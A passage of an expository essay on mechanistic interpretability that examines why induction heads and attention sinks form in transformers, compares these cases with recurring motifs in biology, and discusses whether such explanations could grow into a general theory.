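This is a good optimality explanation in that both the data and the measure of success are independent of the circuit. It also implies that the circuit should be absent if every sequence came from the same three-symbol chain, because a network could then store the nine transition probabilities in its weights and would gain nothing from counting. But the optimum only specifies what the network should output. Any mechanism that counts transitions would do equally well, so the optimum can't explain why the task is split between a previous-token head and an induction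 head.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes Edelman and colleagues for assuming unlimited training data and not exploring whether the model still works under a changed prior. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Edelman and colleagues did train some networks on one distribution of chains and test them on another. The first is more serious for language models, which are trained on a finite amount of text and can memorize some of it.

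### What a single layer would need

In 2024 Clayton Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to perform the induction task. The one-layer model has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, while the two-layer model only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

To see why, suppose a text consists of pairs of tokens followed by a final A. One pair starts with A, and the others start with a filler token. The second token of each pair can be anything. The model has to output the second token of the pair that starts with A. In a one-layer transformer, each position's key and value depend only on its own token and position, so the second tokens contribute the same totals to the final position whichever pair starts with A. Since any pair could start with A, those totals have to encode every second token.

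Olsson and colleagues' small models had about 65,000 possible tokens, so each token carries 16 bits. A text of 8,192 tokens has 4,096 pairs, which at 16 bits each comes to 65,536 bits. One layer of these models has 12 heads, and each head can pass on 64 numbers plus the total that the softmax divides by. At 16 bits per number, that is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, so one layer is far too small to solve every text of this kind.

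But a text of 500 tokens has only 250 pairs, or 4,000 bits, which would fit within the size limit. So that limit alone doesn't explain why in-context learning failed to develop in one-layer models even at the 500th token. A one-layer solution might exist at that length but be very hard to learn.

The result helps explain why the circuit spans two layers. It doesn't explain why a network with enough layers develops the circuit, since a network could also lack induction and have a higher loss. The need for two layers also depends on the architecture. The smeared key removes that need because each key then carries information about two tokens.

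### Repetition in the training data

Whether induction is worth learning depends on the training data. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues studied this in networks that classified images after seeing a few labelled examples. The networks relied more on the examples, and less on what their weights had stored, when similar items came in clusters, when items of the same class varied widely, and when class labels changed. Usually, networks that were better at using one source of information were worse at using the other. They used both well when a few classes were very common and many were rare, as with words in a language. Gautam Reddy later varied the amount of clustering continuously in a similar task.

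Such tasks reward learning from context much more directly than ordinary text does. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, make this criticism of earlier work, including the Markov-chain task, and tested language modelling itself. They generated training text from the word-to-word statistics of real English and controlled two properties:

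- *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text, followed by a different token.
- *Reliability* is how often the token that followed last time follows again.

They trained 60 small models with different combinations. A curve fitted to the results gives the reliability at which a model's best head reaches about half the maximum induction score:

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
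| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency in whether induction heads form. They formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values reversed, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense if the heads form because copying lowers the loss, since copying helps little when the copied token is usually wrong.

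This is close to what Merton asked of a middle-range theory, because it gives a measurable condition under which the circuit should be absent. The condition also seems to matter in natural text. Induction heads did not form when Aoyama and colleagues limited repeated token pairs to 30% of the training passages, or when they cut the passages to 16 tokens or fewer.

Aoyama and colleagues also made artificial data in which the next token didn't depend on the current one, and then added repeated pairs. Even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, which should have made copying very useful, no head reached a high induction score, though other measures showed partial signs of induction. The researchers suggest that the model may never have learned to use past tokens in context. If so, a circuit's usefulness isn't enough to predict that it will form, because training must also be able to produce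 it.

They also fitted a formula for when the heads form:

number of updates = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Here *B* is the number of passages the model processes before each weight update, and *C* is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages of the same length, they should form after about 780 updates, but those updates use 407 million tokens.

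The formula doesn't include model size, yet it fitted models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. But it doesn't seem to hold for every training setup. Olsson and colleagues' small models were trained on about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives roughly 370 million tokens for them, but the phase change began at 2.5 billion. One possible reason is that the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. The formula is therefore an empirical generalization about similar training setups and doesn't explain why the exponents have these values.

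### Why the heads appear suddenly

None of this explains why the heads form so abruptly. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, the networks first gave every symbol the same probability. They then based their predictions on how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and later switched suddenly to counting transitions. The intermediate strategy seems to have delayed the final one. Networks trained on chains where the overall symbol frequencies didn't help prediction learned to count transitions faster.

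The delay probably also occurs because the two heads depend on each other. A previous-token head is of little use until a later head reads its output, and the later head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works. Edelman and colleagues found that the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer's weights are to correct.

Aaditya Singh and colleagues studied this dependence in 2024 using *clamping*, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* as freezing selected activations during training. Clamping lets researchers see how the rest of a circuit develops when one part is already in place. Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three parts whose interaction produces the phase change.

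Such parts can produce a sudden change if their strengths multiply, as in the lottery-ticket account of modular addition. If three equal strengths start at 0.01, they take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 but only 9 more to reach 1, so little seems to change for most of training.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a case with three such strengths. Their simplified two-layer transformer receives a list of items and labels, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. The network has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each item, so it has 114,688 weights when *D* = 64. But if the weights all start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, gradient descent can change them in only 19 independent ways.

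Only three of these mattered at the end of training, and together they make up an induction head. The first makes each label attend to its item, the second makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly faster. So in this task the induction head doesn't need another mechanism to form first, unlike the function-vector heads that began as induction heads.

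Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length takes about four times as many training steps. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where the heads formed earlier when passages were longer. They suggest that a longer passage of natural text gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right token. In the minimal task, a longer list mostly adds distractors. This explanation seems reasonable, but it means that the mathematical result can't predict the timing in real models without information about the data.

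*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the abruptness to the softmax. Its theory covers a single attention layer that learns to output the previous token, and compares attention spread evenly over the text with attention concentrated on the previous position. Like an equilibrium explanation, the theory describes which pattern the data and the network's starting assumptions favour, whether or not training reaches it.

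In a worked example with softmax attention, the favoured attention pattern jumps from nearly even to concentrated at about 300 training sequences. Without the softmax, attention first spreads over the text and then gradually shifts towards the previous position. Ordinary training runs showed the same contrast. The theory therefore predicts that transformers without softmax attention will learn this step less abruptly.

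However, the theory covers only the first half of the circuit, and its task directly rewards copying the previous token. In a language model, this copying is useful only if a later head uses the result. The theory also describes a jump as the amount of data increases, whereas Olsson and colleagues observed one during a single training run. It may explain how a previous-token head can form abruptly, but not why language modelling produces one.

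### The same job with different parts

Not every induction head relies on a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head works at the second A instead of at B. It finds the first A and copies that token's position number to the current position. The induction head then moves this number forward by one and attends to the resulting position. The output is the same, but the first mechanism changes the induction head's keys, while the second changes its query. The second mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, so the architecture affects which circuit a model can use for this function.

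A model can contain several induction heads that do much the same job. Singh and colleagues found that the contributions of such heads add up, so removing one may have little effect if others remain. The task and the data may therefore explain why a model has induction heads but not how many it has.

Other heads extend the algorithm by matching more than one token. Suppose a text contains "red door open", then "blue door shut", and later "red door". An ordinary induction head finds both earlier occurrences of "door" and can't distinguish between them. A head that also matches the word before "door" will predict "open". Researchers call these *n-gram heads*, after the term for a sequence of *n* tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible first step towards one in some two-layer models, where an early head attended slightly further back than the previous token. When the next symbol depends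 on the previous two, matching both is the better strategy, and the optimality argument extends to it directly.

Models without attention could also do induction. Recurrent and state-space models read a text one token at a time and store information about it in a state of fixed size. For Edelman and colleagues' three-symbol task, such a model could keep nine running counts, one for each possible transition, and reach the same optimum without any attention heads. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion possible transitions. A single text contains only a tiny fraction of them, but it isn't known in advance which ones will be needed, so the model has to compress what it has read. A transformer avoids this problem because it keeps the keys and values of every earlier position and can look them up.

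In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues compared several architectures on a related task, in which a model infers the rules of an artificial language from examples in its input. Transformers did better than the recurrent models. The optimal solution was the same for every architecture, so the difference must come from how easily each one can perform or learn the computation.

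## Attention sinks: a useful device or a by-product of softmax?

When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing to the model's computation. Many other heads in language models do the same much of the time. An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention although its content is of little use for predicting the next token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text in a typical prompt.

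Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to run models on very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent 1,024 tokens. Llama-2-13B broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out of this window, with a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced them.

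### An outlet for unused attention

Xiao and colleagues attributed the sink to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. The head interferes least when it puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, because it then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens with the values (0.02, 0.01), (2, 1) and (−1, 3):

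| Situation | Scores | Attention weights | Head's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing relevant | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | (0.03, 0.02) |
| Nothing relevant, first token deleted | –, 1, 0 | –, 0.73, 0.27 | (1.19, 1.54) |
| Second token relevant | 6, 10, 0 | 0.018, 0.982, 0.000 | (1.96, 0.98) |

In the first row, the output is so small that the residual stream barely changes. The second row suggests that Llama-2-13B failed without its first tokens because heads that should have been idle began to add large, irrelevant vectors. In the third row, a strong match overrides the sink, so the head can still work when it is needed.

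Real heads fit this description quite well. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the opening marker. In their example, the marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest.

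### Why the first token?

Every later token can attend to the first token, so it is available as a sink throughout the text. The first token can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never brings it information from other tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. An early MLP layer writes very large values, called *massive activations*, into a few dimensions of the first token's residual stream. The next normalization layer then shrinks all the other dimensions to almost zero. The resulting vector is nearly the same whatever the token was, so heads can learn queries that match its key. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

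Models with other designs can form sinks without this mechanism. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization layers, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with a sink rose from 46% to 61%. Perplexity barely changed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) discusses the possibility that sinks also encourage massive activations, because attention from many later positions concentrates the training signal on the first token.

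The sink's location depends partly on the training data. Gu and colleagues trained small models on text in which they had replaced the first two tokens with random ones, and the sink mostly moved to the second token. When they instead put the same token in second or third place in every passage, the sink formed there.

### Removing the need for a sink

If softmax causes sinks, they should disappear when a head has another way to do nothing. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a fixed value, and varied the size of that value. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave one position more than 30% of its attention on average.

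| Size of the slot's value | Heads with a sink on the slot | Heads with a sink on the first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

The models used the slot when attending to it was nearly harmless and went back to the first token when it wasn't. Loss was nearly the same in all four cases. Only 18.2% of heads in the ordinary model had a sink on the first token, whereas many more heads used the slot when the design included one.

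The same team also replaced softmax with a *sigmoid*, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so all the weights can be close to zero. Only 0.4% of heads then had sinks, but this rose to 30.2% when the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their total. This is strong evidence for the by-product account because the two sigmoid versions differ only in whether the weights must sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.1% to 2.5%, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

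Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a related result for an artificial task. A model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the model gives an ordinary token substantial attention where the output should be zero, that token's value must be close to zero, and the model then can't include its content in the average at the trigger. A one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at almost every non-trigger position. ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of zero, solves the task without a sink.

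The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so sinks can't always be an accident of training. But in this task the first token is the only one with no content, so the proof can't explain why sinks form there in real models. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position.

### Gates and built-in sinks

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Alibaba added gates, which multiply part of the attention computation by learned numbers between 0 and 1. The most effective gate acts on each head's output and depends on the current token, so it can switch the head off directly. These are results for models with 15 billion parameters:

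| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, computed from the tokens attended to | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |

Most of the gain from gating must come from something other than reducing attention sinks, because the gate on the values gave almost four-fifths of the best gate's improvement while leaving nearly two-thirds of the attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets attention compute things that two successive linear steps can't.

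Sinks also did little harm at the text lengths used in training. On a benchmark of long texts, models scored 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without it at 32,000 tokens. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the scores were 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it. They suggest that the sink adapts badly to the change in how the model represents position, though they have no rigorous explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence doesn't match the architectures and text lengths now in use.

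OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a built-in outlet instead. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes it as an extra term in the softmax:

weight on token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*b*) + Σ exp(*s*ₖ))

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *b* is a number learned separately for each head. The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the output. In the three-token example, setting *b* to 6 would serve the same purpose as the first token.

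Wang trained models of four sizes with and without this term. It lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million the estimated reduction was 0.0103, but with a standard error of 0.0084. These gains are small, so models seem to lose little by having to make their own sink.

Wang also distinguishes between abstaining and filtering, both of which gates can do. A head *abstains* when it outputs nothing because its query found no match, and it *filters* when it suppresses a particular value because of its content. A sink only allows a head to abstain. That would explain why the gate on the values improved Qiu and colleagues' models but left much of the sink in place.

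### Limiting how far tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues assume that a pattern this widespread must be useful. They argue that if attention mixes too much information between tokens, the tokens' representations become too similar to tell apart. A sink limits this mixing by keeping many heads inactive.

A simplified calculation shows why depth should matter. Suppose each layer moves every token 10% of the way towards the average of all tokens. The differences between tokens then shrink by a factor of 0.9 per layer. After 32 layers, 3.4% of the original difference is left, and after 126 layers less than 0.0002%. To preserve 3.4% through 126 layers, each layer could mix only 2.6%. Real transformers are not this simple, since MLPs can restore differences, but the account does predict more inactive heads in deeper models. The Llama 3.1 family fits the prediction:

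| Model | Layers | Heads giving the first token over 80% of their attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 32 | 46.0% |
| 70B | 80 | 73.5% |
| 405B | 126 | 78.3% |

These models also differ in the number of heads per layer and in total size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Gu and colleagues, who used a lower threshold, compared several model families and found that sinks clearly increased with size only in Pythia.

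The evidence on context length is better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only passage length. Sinks were almost absent with 128-token passages and much more common with longer ones, while the final losses were similar. The mixing account predicts this, but the by-product account might too, because an idle head has more irrelevant tokens to avoid in a longer text.

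Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the representations of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. But removing the marker may disrupt a model in many ways. In a small model they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma experiment therefore shows that a trained model relies on the sink to limit mixing, but not that sinks formed for that reason.

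A fairer test would repeat the experiment on models trained without sinks. Gated and sigmoid models reach normal or nearly normal losses, so they must avoid mixing enough to ruin their performance. If the effect of changing a word spread no further in them than in ordinary models, that would support the idea that transformers need to limit mixing, but not that they need a sink to do it.

### Different questions, compatible answers

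An attention sink can be both a by-product of softmax and useful to the model, because the two accounts mostly answer different questions. Heads need to be inactive some of the time, either because they have a specialized job or because constant mixing would do damage. Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so an inactive head still has to attend to something. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it. The comparison with a spandrel is only partly right, since training may reinforce the sink for its effect on the loss.

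Some sinks, however, may carry information rather than serve as outlets. According to Wang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process both images and text, in which sinks carry global information that affects the output. Researchers therefore need to check a sink's value vector before dismissing the sink as empty.

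In either case, we can learn little about language from attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that the subject matter of the text made almost no difference, and that 91% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B still had a sink when the input was random tokens. Training data have some influence, since sinks failed to form in models trained on very little text. But removing the requirement that attention weights sum to one nearly eliminated sinks, even with the same training text. Induction heads, by contrast, failed to form when the training data contained too little reliable repetition, even with the same architecture.

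Sinks can also make networks look more alike than they are. If two heads each give the first token 80% of their attention, their attention patterns overlap by at least 80%, even if they have nothing in common in the remaining 20%, where any task-specific work would show up.

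## What the cases share and where they differ

Attention sinks appear in most language models whatever the text, while induction heads depend heavily on it. The other cases differ just as much in what recurs and in how researchers tested the explanation:

| Case | What recurs | How researchers excluded chance | Explanation offered | What they varied to test it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
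| Motifs in the worm's nervous system | Wiring | Shuffled networks and spatial models | The motifs help process information | Only the null model | Degrees and geometry don't fully account for the motifs; their usefulness is untested |
| Feed-forward loop in bacteria | Wiring | Shuffled networks and random graph models | It filters out brief signals | Selection for filtering, in simulated evolution | AND-gated loops were much rarer without that selection |
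| Equal sex ratio | An outcome | No formal test, but many species share it | Parents gain by producing the rarer sex | Number of wasp mothers on a host | Some strains shifted as predicted, others did not |
| Divisive normalization | Algorithm | No null model, but similar effects in several species | It reduces redundancy | The pool, in transformers | Transformers trained normally without it, which doesn't test the explanation for brains |
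| Edge filters | Algorithm | Several training methods produced them | They are a cheap code for natural images | Images, noise and objective | Filters changed with the images and noise, but several objectives gave the same ones |
| Grid cells | Algorithm | Thousands of training runs | Path integration requires them | Form of the output, velocity input | Grids depended more on the form of the output than on the task |
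| Modular addition | Algorithm | Several seeds | It gives the largest margin for weights of a given size | Task and architecture | Features matched the prediction, but the number of frequencies often did not |
| Induction heads | Function, and usually the algorithm | Many models of different sizes | Copying lowers the loss when text repeats | Repetition in the text, number of layers | No heads formed with one layer or with too little reliable repetition |
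| Attention sinks | Function | Many models | Softmax makes attention weights sum to one | That constraint | Sinks nearly disappeared without it |
| Diamonds in small trained networks | Wiring | Randomized networks | They process information as protein networks do | Starting weights | With two of three starting schemes, they were clear before training |

### Recurrence and explanation

Only the three wiring cases compare a count with randomized networks, and the counts have contributed little to the explanations. The diamonds are common because each layer connects to the next, whatever the network has learned. The feed-forward loop has a good candidate explanation, but the support for it comes from experiments and simulations rather than from the count. That explanation also depends on a gate that the usual count doesn't record.

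No one has shown that induction heads are statistically over-represented, but the explanation for them is among the best in the table. Researchers identified a property of the training text and found that the heads failed to form without it. To find out what a pattern depends on, researchers have to change a suspected cause, which a comparison with a null model doesn't do.

Changing one cause at a time can still mislead, because a circuit may need several things at once. In ordinary transformers, induction heads need both reliable repetition and at least two layers:

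| | Too little reliable repetition | Enough reliable repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | No heads | No heads |
| Two or more layers | No heads | Heads form |

Whether the task or the architecture explains a circuit depends on which models are compared. A researcher who trains deep models on different texts will conclude that the data explain the heads, while one who trains models of different depths on the same text will conclude that the architecture does. Both are right about the comparison they made. Architecture and training data also both matter for attention sinks, which depend on softmax but were almost absent in models trained on short passages.

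### Training as a path to an equilibrium

The sex-ratio argument doesn't need the population's history because the alternatives are defined, a process moves the population towards the equilibrium from many starting points, and there is independent evidence for the constraints. Network training meets some of these conditions better than others.

Of the cases compared here, research on learned circuits has the best information about the constraints that shaped the circuits. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the architecture, data, loss and learning rule exactly, and can record every weight and gradient. Biologists have no comparable information about the ancestors of *E. coli*.

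However, the loss alone doesn't determine where training can stop. Near a low point, the loss is roughly *hw*²/2 above its minimum, where *w* is the distance from the low point and *h* is the curvature. The slope is *hw*, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by 1 − η*h*:

| Learning rate η | Gentle low point, *h* = 5 | Sharp low point, *h* = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.95, so training settles slowly | 0.6, so training settles |
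| 0.1 | 0.5, so training settles | −3, so each step overshoots further |

At the higher learning rate, training can't settle at the sharp low point, even if the loss there is just as low, because the curvature *h* is above the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Simon and colleagues describe how, in networks trained on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about this limit and then stays near it. The learning rate therefore constrains where training can settle, although it isn't part of the loss. An optimality explanation that considers only the loss and the size of the weights leaves out this constraint.

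Gradient descent is also a known process, but it need not reach the lowest possible loss, and researchers may stop it before the network has settled. If they had stopped training the main modular-addition network at epoch 5,000, they would have had a different network to explain, one that fitted its training pairs but couldn't yet add new ones.

Rerunning training from many seeds may not satisfy the condition about starting points, because the seeds usually produce starting weights of the same typical size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. A researcher who reran only one version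 with a hundred seeds could conclude that such networks always learn the three directions, or that they never do, depending on the version.

The alternatives are usually the least well-defined part of the explanation. Fisher's argument and the theorem about modular addition each cover a precisely defined set of alternatives, but no one has a similar list for induction heads or grid cells.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) suggests a practical way to find alternative solutions to a task. It trains one network, then trains another on the same task with a penalty if a linear map from the first network's activity can predict the second's. Each further network has to differ from all the earlier ones. On standard neuroscience-style tasks, the new networks stored information in patterns of activity that kept changing, whereas ordinary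 networks use stable or slowly changing states. Some of the new networks performed better than ordinary ones under difficult conditions outside the training range. With a collection like this, researchers could measure the resources each solution needs and check whether ordinary training finds the one that needs the least.

### How the level of description changes the verdict

Networks usually look more alike in what they compute than in how they are connected. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

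This difference between levels is partly guaranteed, since different algorithms can give the same outputs and different wiring can carry out the same algorithm. Weights can also differ without changing what the network computes. For example, ten hidden units can be put in 3,628,800 orders with the same result, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Agreement at any level is therefore informative only if it is greater than the agreement between, say, untrained networks or networks trained on unrelated tasks.

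In some circuits the detailed wiring hardly matters. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) describes *reservoir networks*, whose internal connections are random and never change. Training adjusts only a formula that takes the network's activity as input. In the paper's example, a 20-node reservoir with about 60% of the possible connections missing received a signal made of three overlapping waves. A formula that used seven of the nodes predicted the signal two time units ahead fairly well. Although such a network does a definite job, a motif search should find nothing unusual in it, because its wiring is random.

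A broad description can make agreement trivial, since any two networks that add correctly "perform addition". The right level of description depends on what researchers want to predict. Knowing that a model has induction heads is enough to predict that it will continue a repeated sequence. Predicting the effect of removing the previous-token head also requires knowing how the induction heads find their match, because some use a different mechanism.

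Even at a fixed level, the method of comparison also affects the result. Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence of large models depended crucially on the similarity measure. One common measure, for example, gives a different result when a network has extra copies of a unit, although the copies add no information.

### Do demanding tasks leave few solutions?

If only a few kinds of network can do a task, two networks that do it are likely to be similar, and the task explains why. Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins call this the *contravariance principle*, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. They define one task as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. The harder task then can't have more solutions than the easier one, so the principle is true by definition, as they acknowledge.

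A circuit with three binary inputs has eight possible input combinations, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning an output of 0 or 1 to each combination. A task that specifies the output for two of the combinations leaves 64 rules, and a task that specifies all eight leaves one. But many circuits with different algorithms and wiring can follow that one rule. Having few solutions also doesn't mean they are similar, since a harder task might eliminate 98 of 100 solutions and leave the two that differ most.

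The best evidence for the principle comes from vision. When researchers train networks only to name the objects in photographs, the networks' internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in the visual cortex, and networks that do the task better tend to predict the neurons better. Early layers match early visual areas best, and later layers match later ones. This match would be surprising if the task had many unrelated solutions. However, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks also often predict neurons substantially better than chance, though usually not as well as trained ones. Some of the match must therefore come from the architecture.

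Yamins and Nayebi also formalized the principle as theorems. They call two networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map, plus constants, converts one network's activity into the other's. The networks are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. According to their first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned just before a layer's ReLU step and at the next layer, every unit the task uses has a match in the other network.

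A linear map can't move the point where a ReLU switches on. Suppose network A has units that receive *x* and *y*, and network B has units that receive *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Before the ReLU, a linear map converts one pair into the other. After the ReLU, A's outputs change slope only where *x* or *y* is zero, while B's change slope where *x* = −*y* or *x* = *y*. No weighted sum of A's outputs can reproduce B's, so the networks can't stay aligned if the next layer uses both pairs.

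The theorem also includes a measure of difficulty, the smallest number of units in a layer that the task requires:

share of matched units ≥ required units / all units in the layer

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 60, at least 60% must match. If the task requires five, the theorem guarantees only that 5% match. This fraction is useful because researchers can define it without first comparing the networks. Yamins and Nayebi have not estimated it for a real network, but suggest doing so by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

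A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier ones, except for rare settings of the weights. The theorem requires the networks to be *minimal*, which roughly means they have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still have to test whether real networks and brains are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptions. Minimality seems doubtful for language models, where several induction heads can do the same job.

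The condition on the last layer is also strict enough to exclude some networks that give the same answers. In Zhong and colleagues' account of modular addition, the clock algorithm's scores depend only on the sum, while the pizza algorithm's also depend on which two numbers were added. No fixed map can therefore convert the clock's scores into the pizza's, so the theorem doesn't apply. When a task requires only the right answer, more than one algorithm may be able to solve it.

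Simple tasks often have several solutions, as the principle predicts. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task and one loss. For harder tasks, Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike across seeds but their weights less alike. This gives the principle some support for algorithms but suggests that it may not hold for wiring.

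But networks can also reach the same solution to an easy task because training favours one of several, as in the memory task that Qian and Pehlevan studied. The networks that were required to differ from earlier ones likewise found solutions that ordinary training seldom reaches. Similarity between trained networks is therefore poor evidence that a task has only one solution.

Researchers can analyse a network most completely when its task is simple, but simple tasks are also the least likely to determine which solution the network learns. Cao and Yamins conclude that neuroscientists should study difficult, natural tasks from the start instead of reducing them to simple ones. That may be good advice for comparing models with brains, but following it makes individual circuits harder to work out.

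### Could these explanations become a theory?

Simon and colleagues (April 2026) think that the beginnings of a general theory are already visible in five lines of research:

- simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinite width, in which training becomes simpler
- laws for aggregate quantities, such as the power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation
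- methods for separating the effects of training settings, which let engineers tune a small model and use the same settings on a large one
- behaviour that recurs across architectures and datasets

Simon and colleagues want the eventual theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions and be explicit about where it fails. They compare this theory to physics, circuit research to biology and, at a higher level, the study of models' capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Theorists could check the assumptions of circuit research, such as the idea that features correspond to directions in a network's activity or that circuits sit in particular components. They could also explain how circuits form. Circuit research in turn gives theorists definite findings to explain, and Simon and colleagues cite induction heads and Fourier features as two that it has already provided.

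The argument from recurrence is that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should have a fairly simple description. Attention sinks fit this well, but the relevant feature the models share is softmax, a part of the architecture that their designers chose. Recurrence therefore gives reason to expect a simple explanation, but it doesn't show whether to look for it in the data or in the architecture.

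Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Modular addition is such a case, although it has the most complete mathematical derivation in the table. They include it among the solvable examples that theorists can learn from, but acknowledge that no single framework covers them yet.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) calls for clearer standards of explanation. It objects that many interpretability studies treat finding a component that affects a behaviour as an explanation, without describing what the component does. By this standard, the induction-head circuit in small models is an explanation, unlike a list of important heads.

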